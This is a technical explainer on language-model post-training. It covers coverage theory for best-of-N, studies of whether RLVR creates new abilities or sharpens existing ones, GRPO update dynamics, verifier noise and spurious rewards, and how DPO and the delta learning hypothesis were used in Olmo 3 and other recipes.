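Models A and B have equal losses, but A is better with few samples and B is better with many. Model A's coverage profile at $N = 1{,}000$ is 0.1, which matches its shortfall of 10 points. In experiments on a graph reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that coverage predicted success better than the KL divergence from the data did when $N$ was large. Coverage sometimes got worse during training even as the KL divergence improved.

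Their main theorem explains why predicting text still tends to produce good coverage. Suppose that the class of models $\Pi$ contains the distribution that generated the data, and let $\hat\pi$ be the model that makes $n$ training examples most likely. For $N \ge 8$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its coverage profile for the data distribution is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\log N}\, \inf_{\varepsilon > 0}\left\{\frac{\log \mathcal{N}(\Pi, \varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\right\} + \frac{\log \mathcal{N}(\Pi, c\log N) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

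Here $c$ is a constant and $\mathcal{N}(\Pi, \varepsilon)$ measures the complexity of the class. It is the number of models needed to approximate every model in $\Pi$ to within $\varepsilon$ in the log-probability of any response. The bound shrinks with more data, and its first part also shrinks as $N$ grows.

The bound does not depend explicitly on response length. By contrast, the KL divergence of a whole response can grow in proportion to its length, so a prediction based on it would require exponentially more samples for longer responses. KL divergence can also be infinite when a model fails to cover only a small part of the data. If a response makes up 0.1% of the data and a model trains on 500 examples, there is a 61% chance that the model never sees that response. The model may then assign it a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

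The theorem doesn't guarantee that a model can solve a particular task, because the pretraining data must contain good responses with reasonable probability. If the data distribution gives a right answer 10% of the time and the model fails to cover 1% of the data at the level $N/10$, best-of-$N$ could fail on about 10% of questions. Like much of preference theory, the theorem also assumes realizability, although Chen and colleagues proved weaker guarantees without it.

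Coverage has been proved necessary for best-of-$N$, but for GRPO some form of it is only thought to be necessary. The claims differ because best-of-$N$ samples from a fixed model, while GRPO changes the model during training. Training on easier questions may raise the model's success rate on a hard question before it has ever answered that question correctly.

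## What does RLVR need that preference theory does not supply?

Preference theory describes the best policy for a given reward and how much data a developer needs to get near it. It leaves open whether training can produce solutions that the starting model would never have found, and how one reward at the end of a rollout can improve the hundreds of steps before it. Since 2025, researchers have partly answered these and several related questions with proofs or measurements, mostly on small models. In each case, at least one of the five assumptions behind preference theory fails.

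### Does RLVR create abilities or make existing ones more likely?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, approached this question by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If a base model solves a problem within 256 attempts, RLVR can only have made success more frequent. They sampled $n$ responses per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged this estimate over all problems:

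$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

A problem with 2 correct responses out of 256 has a pass@1 of 0.8% and a pass@128 of 75%.

They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR, on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models were better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and overtook them, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at $k = 128$. The same pattern developed during a single GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

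| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After RLVR, accuracy on new problems nearly tripled, but the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by five percentage points. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, the count fell from 23 to 20, although the 20 included one that the base model had not solved.

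A base model could reach some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on questions it rarely answered correctly. On 25 GSM8K questions, the base model was correct less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them at least one response had sound reasoning. The same was true for five out of six of the hardest AIME questions, leaving out one ambiguous case. Luck is an even less likely explanation for the coding results, because a program rarely passes all its unit tests by chance.

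Preference theory relies on a KL penalty to preserve variety, but adding one with $\beta = 0.001$ left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. At such a small weight, the formula for the optimal policy allows almost any change, so the theory predicts little benefit from the penalty but doesn't explain the drop in pass@128. Unlike the RLVR models, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every $k$.

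For a single question considered alone, the formula for the optimal policy keeps a success rate of exactly zero at zero. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that the same holds for a family of training algorithms. But a real model's success rate is rarely exactly zero, and training on other questions may raise it, so the proof doesn't settle what RLVR can do across a training set.

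### Longer training and closer checking

Most of the runs that Yue and colleagues examined were short and covered one kind of task. NVIDIA's ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, replacing the reference policy from time to time so the model would keep exploring. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), ProRL's developers found new reasoning patterns but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. The developers suspected that earlier experiments had stopped before real exploration began.

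Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL and other models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. They counted the problems that each model could solve before and after RLVR:

| Model after RLVR | Solved before and after | Only after | Only before | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
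| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more solvable problems than it gained in training. With 8,192 attempts, ProRL's starting model solved 93.3% of the 2024 AIME, against 83.3% for the first version of ProRL. Still, training made some new problems solvable, and the gains varied with the starting model. ProRL started from a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so further training may have had less to add. For OLMo 2, the new problems were about 10% of those it could solve after training.

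The gains came mainly in two kinds of task. In some, such as coloring a graph so that no two neighbors share a color, the starting model could carry out the individual moves but rarely combined them correctly. In others, it was partly competent but didn't write its answer in the format needed to earn the reward.

Wen and colleagues object to pass@k because it gives credit for correct answers reached through wrong reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if its answer is correct and its reasoning is accurate and complete. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. On this measure, the 32-billion-parameter DAPO model scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024.

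This result is hard to reconcile with the hand-checked responses, where the base model's rare successes usually included sound reasoning. The hand check covered only about 30 questions, and the automated check covered far more responses, but its judge may have scored longer explanations higher. A short solution that skips steps can fail a test of completeness, and Wu and colleagues measured an average of 1,426 tokens per response for the base model and 4,989 for DAPO.

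### Why pass@256 can fall while a model learns

A falling pass@256 could also be a side effect of training too long on problems the model has already solved. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues this from the formula for pass@k, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ for a problem with success rate $p$. A small increase in $p$ raises pass@k by about $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times that increase. At a success rate of one in eight, pass@256 is already within $10^{-14}$ of 1. Further training on that problem can barely improve pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's probability on fewer solutions.

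A problem can produce one correct rollout in a group of eight even if its true success rate is far below one in eight. At a true rate of 0.5%, 4% of groups contain a correct rollout, and pass@256 is only 72%. Chen and colleagues allow for this by averaging over the success rates consistent with the observed rollouts. By that calculation, groups with no correct rollouts still account for 97% of the possible benefit to pass@256.

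Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 mathematics problems. Between the 5th and 20th epochs, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they instead updated the model only on problems for which every sampled response was wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. GRPO provides no learning signal on such problems, so they gave each wrong response a reward of −1 without subtracting the mean. The updates then made those responses less likely and shifted probability to other responses.

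A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On the three other benchmarks, the method stayed within half a point of the base model at $k = 256$, and its pass@1 was up to 2.5 points below GRPO's. These results show that RLVR doesn't have to reduce coverage, but they are weaker evidence that it can expand coverage much.

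### How better steps can add up to a new ability

A model can learn to solve a long problem by getting better at the individual steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem with five independent steps. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. Raising the success rate on each step to 70% raises that probability to $0.7^5$, or 17%.

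They tested this with four invented systems of algebra, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's Cube and one on the rotors of an Enigma machine. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the chains that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%.

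Whether these abilities are new depends on the definition. Wang and colleagues say that a model lacks an ability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling, but 128 failures show only that the success rate is probably below 2.3%. In their five-step example, a model with a success rate of 0.24% would fail all 128 attempts 73% of the time. That model would count as already able to solve the problem by the standard of Yue and colleagues, who sometimes allowed 1,024 attempts. In practice, raising the success rate from 0.24% to 17% can still make a useless model useful.

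Smaller studies support both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolates 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mostly fixed the format of answers, but 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even when format didn't count.

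Studies of models' internal activity also report different effects of RLVR. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable connection to reasoning early in training but had one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR changed a model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. These findings are compatible, since a model could develop new features for planning while its representation of arithmetic errors stays the same.

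None of these experiments establishes an upper limit on what RLVR can do. The largest models had 32 billion parameters, and most of the runs were short. In late 2026, AI systems proved long-open conjectures, which are far harder than anything in these benchmarks. But the developers have not disclosed how they trained those systems, so we can't tell from the proofs whether reinforcement learning created the ability or made an existing one more reliable.

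Preference theory cannot settle the matter because it assumes a fixed dataset (assumption 2), which makes coverage a property of the starting point. In RLVR, coverage changes as the model learns, and a theory of new abilities would have to predict those changes.

### The gradient gap and the size of an update

Most preference theorems compare policies that minimize a loss and do not describe how training reaches them. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, study the path instead. For one prompt, they define the gradient gap as

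$$g^+ - g^- = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ right}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ wrong}\big].$$

This is the same difference between right and wrong responses that connects GRPO with DPO.

Suppose an update moves the parameters a distance $\eta$ in a direction $w$ of length 1, and let $\Delta\mu = w \cdot (g^+ - g^-)$ measure how well that direction agrees with the gradient gap. If $p_k$ is the success rate after $k$ updates, then for steps that are not too large,

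$$\log\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} \;\ge\; \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} + \eta\,\Delta\mu - c\,\eta^2.$$

The constant $c$ depends on how large the gradients of the log-probabilities can be and how quickly they change. The gain grows in proportion to the step size, but the possible loss grows with the square of the step size. With $\Delta\mu = 2$ and $c = 10$, a step of 0.1 raises the log-odds of success by at least 0.1. At a step of 0.2 the guaranteed gain is zero, and at 0.3 the log-odds could fall by as much as 0.3.

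If every step stays below $\Delta\mu/(2c)$, the success rate never falls, and it approaches 100% if the sum of $\eta\,\Delta\mu$ over all updates grows without bound. For example, a model that starts at 10% reaches at least 86% by the time this sum reaches 8. If the sum levels off and the steps shrink quickly enough, the success rate stalls below 100%.

Suk and Duan also constructed a case in which every update points in a helpful direction, but the steps are so large that the success rate falls at every update and approaches zero. This can happen when wrong responses are much more varied than right ones. An update that makes the average wrong response less likely can make some unusual ones more likely, and with a large step this effect outweighs the gain. Language models may be prone to this, since most problems have many more ways to go wrong than to go right.

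The safe step size also depends on the length of the responses. The gradient for a response is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses allow larger and more erratic changes. For responses with a typical length of $T$ tokens, the largest safe step is roughly proportional to

$$\Delta\mu\,\frac{1-p}{T}.$$

Doubling the length $T$ halves the safe step. At a fixed learning rate, GRPO's update is proportional to $\Delta\mu\sqrt{p(1-p)}/T$, so it also halves. But the ratio of GRPO's step to the safe step grows with the success rate $p$, as $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The ratio is three times as large at a success rate of 90% as at 50%, and about ten times as large at 99%. Suk and Duan suggest that this is why some runs stall before they reach 100%.

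Dr. GRPO has the opposite problem. Its update is proportional to $\Delta\mu\, p(1-p)$, which shrinks fast enough as the success rate rises but doesn't shrink with length. If responses grow from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens during training, a learning rate that was safe at first may become ten times too high. Dividing each rollout's contribution to the update by the same typical length would keep the updates small without bringing back GRPO's bias toward long wrong answers.

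The theory covers one prompt at a time, and Suk and Duan tested it on a simulated choice among 100 options, not on a language model. In a real batch, a step that is safe for one prompt may be too large for another. Developers also usually train with optimizers that rescale the gradients, as Wang and colleagues did, so the formulas don't translate directly into a learning rate. The formulas do show that response length helps determine whether RLVR is stable. Length has no role in theorems that use assumption 4, which treats a whole response as a single action.

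### Learning to backtrack

RLVR can also teach a model to recover from mistakes. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves this in a simplified setting where reasoning is a search through a maze. The maze has a fork with $W$ branches. Each branch is a chain of $K$ sections with a possible target at the end, and each section has $L$ parallel paths across it. The model chooses its next move based only on the path it is on and the direction it is facing. It has no information about which branch holds the target, so it must be able to leave a wrong branch and try another.

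Before post-training, the model picks at random among the available moves, including turning around. SFT then trains it on the shortest routes to the targets. These routes only go forward, so the model learns to always continue when facing forward. They contain no dead ends, so its behavior when facing backward doesn't change. After crossing a section backward, it has one way to continue toward the fork and $L$ ways to turn around. If it turns around, it is facing forward again, so it continues all the way back to the dead end.

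RLVR trains the model on routes it generates, with a reward of 1 for reaching the target minus a penalty for the number of moves. Wei and Kim proved that the model learns to keep moving in the direction it faces, whether forward or backward. Its expected search time is then proportional to $WK$, while the SFT model's is proportional to $WL^K$.

In their simulation, with 15 branches, 15 sections and 5 parallel paths, the RLVR model's search time fell to 900 moves. The SFT model would need more than 30 billion moves to get out of one wrong branch. SFT makes the model worse than it was before training, when it would need fewer than 52,000 moves on average to find the target, by a standard formula for random walks.

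This proof depends mainly on the length penalty. Each rollout continues until it reaches the target, so all rollouts earn the reward of 1 and differ only in the number of moves. Wei and Kim expect the same result if rollouts have a time limit, but they did not prove it.

The advantage also comes from the data, since SFT can teach backtracking too. When Wei and Kim used SFT to train the original model on the RLVR model's routes, which included dead ends and retreats, its search time was again proportional to $WK$. This may help explain why developers can distill reasoning into smaller models by SFT. It also suggests that polished solutions, such as those in a textbook, are poor training data for search.

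A preference dataset could have the same gap as the shortest routes. If people compare only finished solutions without dead ends, DPO gets no information about how to leave a dead end. Assumption 2 fails because the useful data do not exist before training. Assumption 3 also fails, since the proof has no KL penalty and the trained policy moves as far from its starting point as the task requires.

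### One reward for hundreds of steps

In the maze, a single reward at the end of a route improves the choices along the way. Each choice gets credit according to how much it shortens the rest of the route on average. One rollout gives little information about a single choice, but over many rollouts the effects of the other choices average out. Wei and Kim found that this credit can have the wrong sign early in training. A model facing backward in the middle of a branch may be returning from a dead end or may have just turned around at random. Continuing backward helps in the first case and wastes moves in the second, so some early updates discourage it. As the model stops turning around at random, facing backward usually means it is returning from a dead end, and the updates start to encourage continuing.

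Their proof uses the exact average over all possible rollouts, but a developer has only a sample. Suppose one choice in a long task raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%. With 1,250 rollouts that make the choice and 1,250 that don't, the standard error of the measured difference is also two percentage points, so the effect is hard to tell from chance. GRPO doesn't measure each choice separately, but the same sampling noise affects its updates.

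Success is also rarer on long tasks. The typical software engineering rollout in Microsoft's training had 249 turns. If every turn had to be right, a model that was right on 99% of turns would finish only 8% of such tasks, and one that was right on 99.9% would finish 78%. Real tasks don't require every turn to be right, because a model can notice a failed test and repair its mistake. This ability to backtrack matters more as tasks grow longer.

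Preference theory avoids this problem through assumption 4, which treats the response as a single action, so there are no steps to divide the credit between. This is a bigger simplification for a task in which the model takes hundreds of actions and receives their results than for a letter of condolence.

### Training on old rollouts

Long rollouts also blur the distinction between offline and on-policy training. Some rollouts take far longer than others, so a developer must either leave chips idle until the slowest finish, or keep updating the model and later train on rollouts from older versions.

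Importance sampling can in principle correct for the difference between the policy that generated a rollout and the policy being trained, but small changes multiply over a long rollout. Suppose updates have changed the log-probability of each token by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. For 1,000 tokens, the logarithm of the rollout's importance weight has a standard deviation of 0.32, so most weights are between about 0.7 and 1.4. For 100,000 tokens, the standard deviation is 3.2, and weights above 20 or below 1/20 are common. Clipping the weights keeps training stable but biases the updates.

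Suk and Duan cite work showing that giving successes more weight than failures can improve training on old rollouts. A likely reason is that old successes remain useful examples, while the current model may no longer make the old mistakes. Lowering the probability of those mistakes further teaches the model little and shifts probability to other outputs, as in DPO's likelihood displacement.

Assumption 2 fails here. The data come from a mixture of past policies that changes throughout the run, so they are neither the fixed set from one reference policy that the offline theorems require nor fresh samples from the current policy.

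### Wrong rewards and irrelevant ones

A verifier's mistakes do less harm when they are spread evenly. Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction $a$ of correct responses and a fraction $b$ of wrong ones. At a true success rate of $p$, the average reward is

$$b + (a-b)\,p.$$

If $a$ and $b$ stay constant, the gradient of this reward is the true gradient multiplied by $a-b$. A verifier that rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts 20% of wrong ones shrinks the gradient by 30% but doesn't change its direction.

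Wen and colleagues proved a similar result for reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning does so 30% of the time, and one rollout in five is sound. GRPO then gives sound rollouts an average advantage of +0.97 and flawed ones −0.24, even though the verifier checks only the answer. Besides large groups, the theorem requires only that sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning.

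But it treats all flawed reasoning alike. In the same example, the average reward is 0.42, so a shortcut that reaches the right answer 60% of the time has an average advantage of +0.36. Training makes that shortcut more common, although it makes flawed reasoning as a whole less common at first. Similarly, if the verifier accepts a certain kind of wrong response, $b$ starts to rise once the policy starts producing it, and the even-error calculation no longer holds.

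Assumption 1 fails here because a verifier can accept one kind of bad response every time, whereas the Bradley–Terry model treats such errors as random.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that even rewards unrelated to correctness could improve a model. Wu and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt that gains from RLVR always reflect better reasoning. The effect depended heavily on the base model, with Qwen's mathematics models improving and Llama and OLMo models mostly not.

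A random reward shouldn't teach a model anything on average, because the advantages are unrelated to the responses and their effects on the gradient cancel. GRPO's clipping can prevent this cancellation. With the usual limits, a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1, but updates that lower its probability stop having an effect below 0.72. Random rewards can therefore make likely tokens more likely. This raises accuracy if the model's most common approach to mathematics is also its best, but otherwise brings no benefit.

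Part of the gain can also come from format. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any marked box in a response, not just in one particular place, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. A reward that encourages the expected format can therefore raise scores without improving the model's mathematics. To measure how much a verifier contributes, a developer can also train the same model with random rewards and with format-only rewards, then repeat the comparison on a base model from another family.

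## When does DPO still improve a reasoning model?

DPO can still improve a reasoning model after imitation has stopped helping. The Allen Institute relied on this when it trained Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning versions of Olmo 3, with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. It based the preference data on the delta learning hypothesis, which is that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if neither is good enough to imitate.

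### The delta learning hypothesis

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) consider pairs whose preferred response is no better than what the model can already write. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses does nothing or makes the model worse. They hypothesize that training the model to prefer these responses to even weaker ones can still lead it to write better responses than the preferred ones. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair.

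In their simplest test, they counted bold section headings. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, because the model began to turn nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned that more headings are better, and the pairs set no upper limit.

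In a test of general quality, an 8-billion-parameter Llama was trained with DPO to prefer its own responses to those of the 3-billion-parameter version. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own responses instead lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the model achieved it with only its own responses as the preferred examples.

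### Replacing Tülu 3's preference data

The largest experiment started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. To build the original preference data, the Allen Institute had a pool of strong models respond to 271,000 prompts and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score the responses. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every preferred response from one small model and every rejected response from the next smaller model in the same family. They used no judge, so the label depended only on model size.

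With Llama models of 3 and 1 billion parameters, DPO raised accuracy on the GSM8K math problems from 76.0% to 81.5%. In *Research in the Wild*, a talk on taking this research into Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert (2026) reported that SFT lowered accuracy to 70.3% when it used the larger Llama's responses and to 46.4% when it used the smaller one's.

| Preference data | Average score of the preferred model | Tülu's average after DPO | Tülu's GSM8K after DPO |
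|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 57.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | 84.2 |

The best of the datasets built from small models' responses matched the original one. But it isn't the cleanest evidence for the hypothesis, because its preferred responses came from Qwen 3B and were not weak on competition math. Qwen 3B scores 63.1% on a set of those problems, while Tülu scored only 31.2% before DPO. Llama 3B scores 75.7% on GSM8K, nearly level with Tülu. Qwen 1.5B is the stricter test, since it solves only 66.2% of GSM8K and its responses still helped Tülu improve by 3.8 points.

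Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, with GPT-4o rating the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the gap between the two ratings up to about 0.55 and then leveled off. Improving the preferred responses also stopped helping much once they came from a model about as good as Tülu. Two pairings made Tülu worse. In both, the preferred responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model, and the rejected ones came from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. DPO made both the preferred and the rejected responses less likely in these cases, an effect called likelihood displacement. This may be especially harmful here because both responses were much better than Tülu's own.

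### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues proved that delta learning can work in logistic regression, a model that chooses between two labels. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and its correct label is 1 if $\theta^* \cdot x \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. A student with weights $\theta_0$ and two teachers with weights $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ apply the same rule, using their own weights in place of $\theta^*$. Each one's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of these angles, with $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$, so that $\theta_c$ is the better teacher.

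The student trains to prefer the better teacher's label $y_c$ to the other teacher's label $y_r$. The loss is $-(\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x))$, which resembles the DPO loss without its reference policy or its weighting of pairs. The update from one pair is proportional to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$, so inputs on which the teachers agree have no effect. Averaged over all inputs, the update is proportional to

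$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

The part of $v$ that points along $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however bad both teachers are. The rest of $v$ comes from their errors. A suitable amount of training improves the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, \langle e_0, e_v \rangle > 0,$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of $\theta_0/\|\theta_0\|$ and $v$ perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The subtracted term is large only if the teachers' errors point the same way as the student's. In high dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so this rarely happens. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

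Suppose all three models' errors are perpendicular. The teachers then disagree on 44% of inputs, with the better one right on 27% and wrong on 17%. If training stops at the best moment, the student's accuracy rises from 80% to 80.2%. Training about twice as long cancels the gain, and training indefinitely would bring the student down to 57%, below both teachers. So the theorem explains why an improvement is possible, but not why Tülu gained up to six points or why the benefit of a larger gap levels off. Geng and colleagues attribute the leveling off to the greater complexity of language models.

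On the Interconnects podcast, Timbers compared delta learning to guidance in image generators, which can improve a model's output by using the difference between later and earlier checkpoints of that model.

### How Olmo 3 used the hypothesis

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes preference data for Olmo 3 Think that pairs preferred responses from Qwen3 32B with rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, both including reasoning. The 200,000 prompts covered chat, mathematics, code, science and safety. The team filtered the preferred responses, for example to remove mentions of other developers, but not the rejected ones, because their mistakes could provide a useful contrast.

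They first compared DPO with imitation on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Imitating the preferred responses with more SFT lowered the score on every benchmark and brought the average down to 64.5. DPO on the pairs raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9.

Ettinger and colleagues suspect that imitation failed because the preferred responses were weaker than the SFT data the model had already seen. But Qwen3 32B, which generated those responses, averages 83.2 on these benchmarks, far above the Olmo model being trained. The experiment therefore suggests that learning from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses can help even when imitating the preferred ones hurts, but it doesn't test whether weak responses can improve a stronger model. DPO may have let Olmo keep learning from a better model when SFT no longer could.

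To find out whether DPO also helps the next stage, they ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on the 7-billion-parameter model with and without DPO first:

| Training stages | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (code) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
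| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO alone beat 1,000 steps of RLVR alone, and DPO followed by RLVR worked best. Ettinger and colleagues write that RLVR brings greater improvements after DPO. By these averages, RLVR after DPO reaches a higher final score than RLVR alone but adds slightly less, 1.4 points instead of 1.8. DPO also lowered the IFEval score by two points, but RLVR more than made up the loss. Each row comes from a single evaluation run, so differences of a point or less on one benchmark mean little.

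The DPO model's outputs were less varied (lower entropy), but it had higher pass@k on AIME problems than the SFT model at every $k$ up to 32. This could make it a better starting point for RLVR, which often turns occasional successes into frequent ones. The SFT model could still overtake it beyond 32 attempts, as base models overtook their RLVR versions in Yue and colleagues' tests. But DPO on Qwen3's responses may have worked more like distillation, which raised pass@k in those tests.

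The 32-billion-parameter model shows what happens when RLVR continues for longer. The Allen Institute stopped after 750 steps for Olmo 3 and later extended the run to 2,300 steps for Olmo 3.1:

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RLVR, 750 steps | RLVR, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
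| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO accounted for most of the improvement on code. On AIME, it accounted for 71% of the gain by step 750 but only 38% by step 2,300. In chat, DPO added 9.5 points, and the longer RLVR run removed all of them, even though a grader was scoring chat responses during that run.

### What went wrong in practice

The Allen Institute also used DPO for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long reasoning trace. Its first attempt updated the older recipe with a better judge and better models to write the responses, but the new data did not improve on the old. Nearly all the responses were now good, so the two responses in each pair differed little in quality. Ettinger and colleagues fixed this by including responses from weak models in every set and always using the worst response as the rejected one. They got the best results by combining these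 pairs with pairs from a large and a small Qwen model.

Length bias was another problem. Larger models write longer responses, and judges tend to prefer longer responses, so DPO makes a model more verbose as well as better. In the chat data, the team kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores in mathematics, but people who tried the models nearly always preferred the shorter answers. The model trained this way also did better after RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that, at 7 billion parameters, a concise model made better use of the 8,000 tokens that RLVR allowed per response.

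Geng and Lambert described several problems that academic studies of DPO had not prepared them for. Models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. One version did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in use, which they traced to length bias. The effect of prompt choice was hard to predict, and Ettinger and colleagues found that adding more coding prompts could lower coding scores. The best amount of data differed between kinds of task, so more data did not always help. At full scale, a problem with the training loss went away only after changes to the software that splits the model across chips.

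The best SFT model was also not the best starting point for DPO. Geng and Lambert had one SFT model that scored lower than another but became much better after DPO. A team that optimizes each stage separately would discard the lower-scoring model. To avoid this, the team has to run DPO, and possibly RLVR, on several SFT models before choosing one.

### SmolLM3, LFM2 and Nemotron 3

Other developers used DPO at different points in training. For SmolLM3, released in July 2025, Hugging Face applied DPO to reasoning traces after SFT and used no reinforcement learning. According to Geng and Lambert, its developers arrived at preference data much like Olmo's.

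Lambert describes two more recipes from late 2025. Liquid AI trained LFM2 on semi-online data with a form of DPO that divides log-probabilities by response length, then ran a final RLVR stage. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 used mixed preference optimization, which combines DPO with binary classifier optimization, a method that learns from single responses labeled good or bad. A reward model that writes out its judgments scored the data. Like Olmo 3, both recipes used preference training that takes fairly little compute, but NVIDIA left DPO out of Nemotron 3 Ultra half a year later.

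### Is DPO only good enough for a solid model?

Lambert concludes that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. He thinks DPO still works outside recipes like Olmo's, but that most laboratories have the engineers to use methods that can produce better models.

The evidence suggests that RLVR has a higher ceiling than DPO. DPO's benefits leveled off as the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses grew, and too much preference data made Olmo worse. RLVR was still improving Olmo 3.1 when the Allen Institute ran out of compute at 2,300 steps. For a developer with a large budget who could use only one of the two methods, RLVR would be the better choice.

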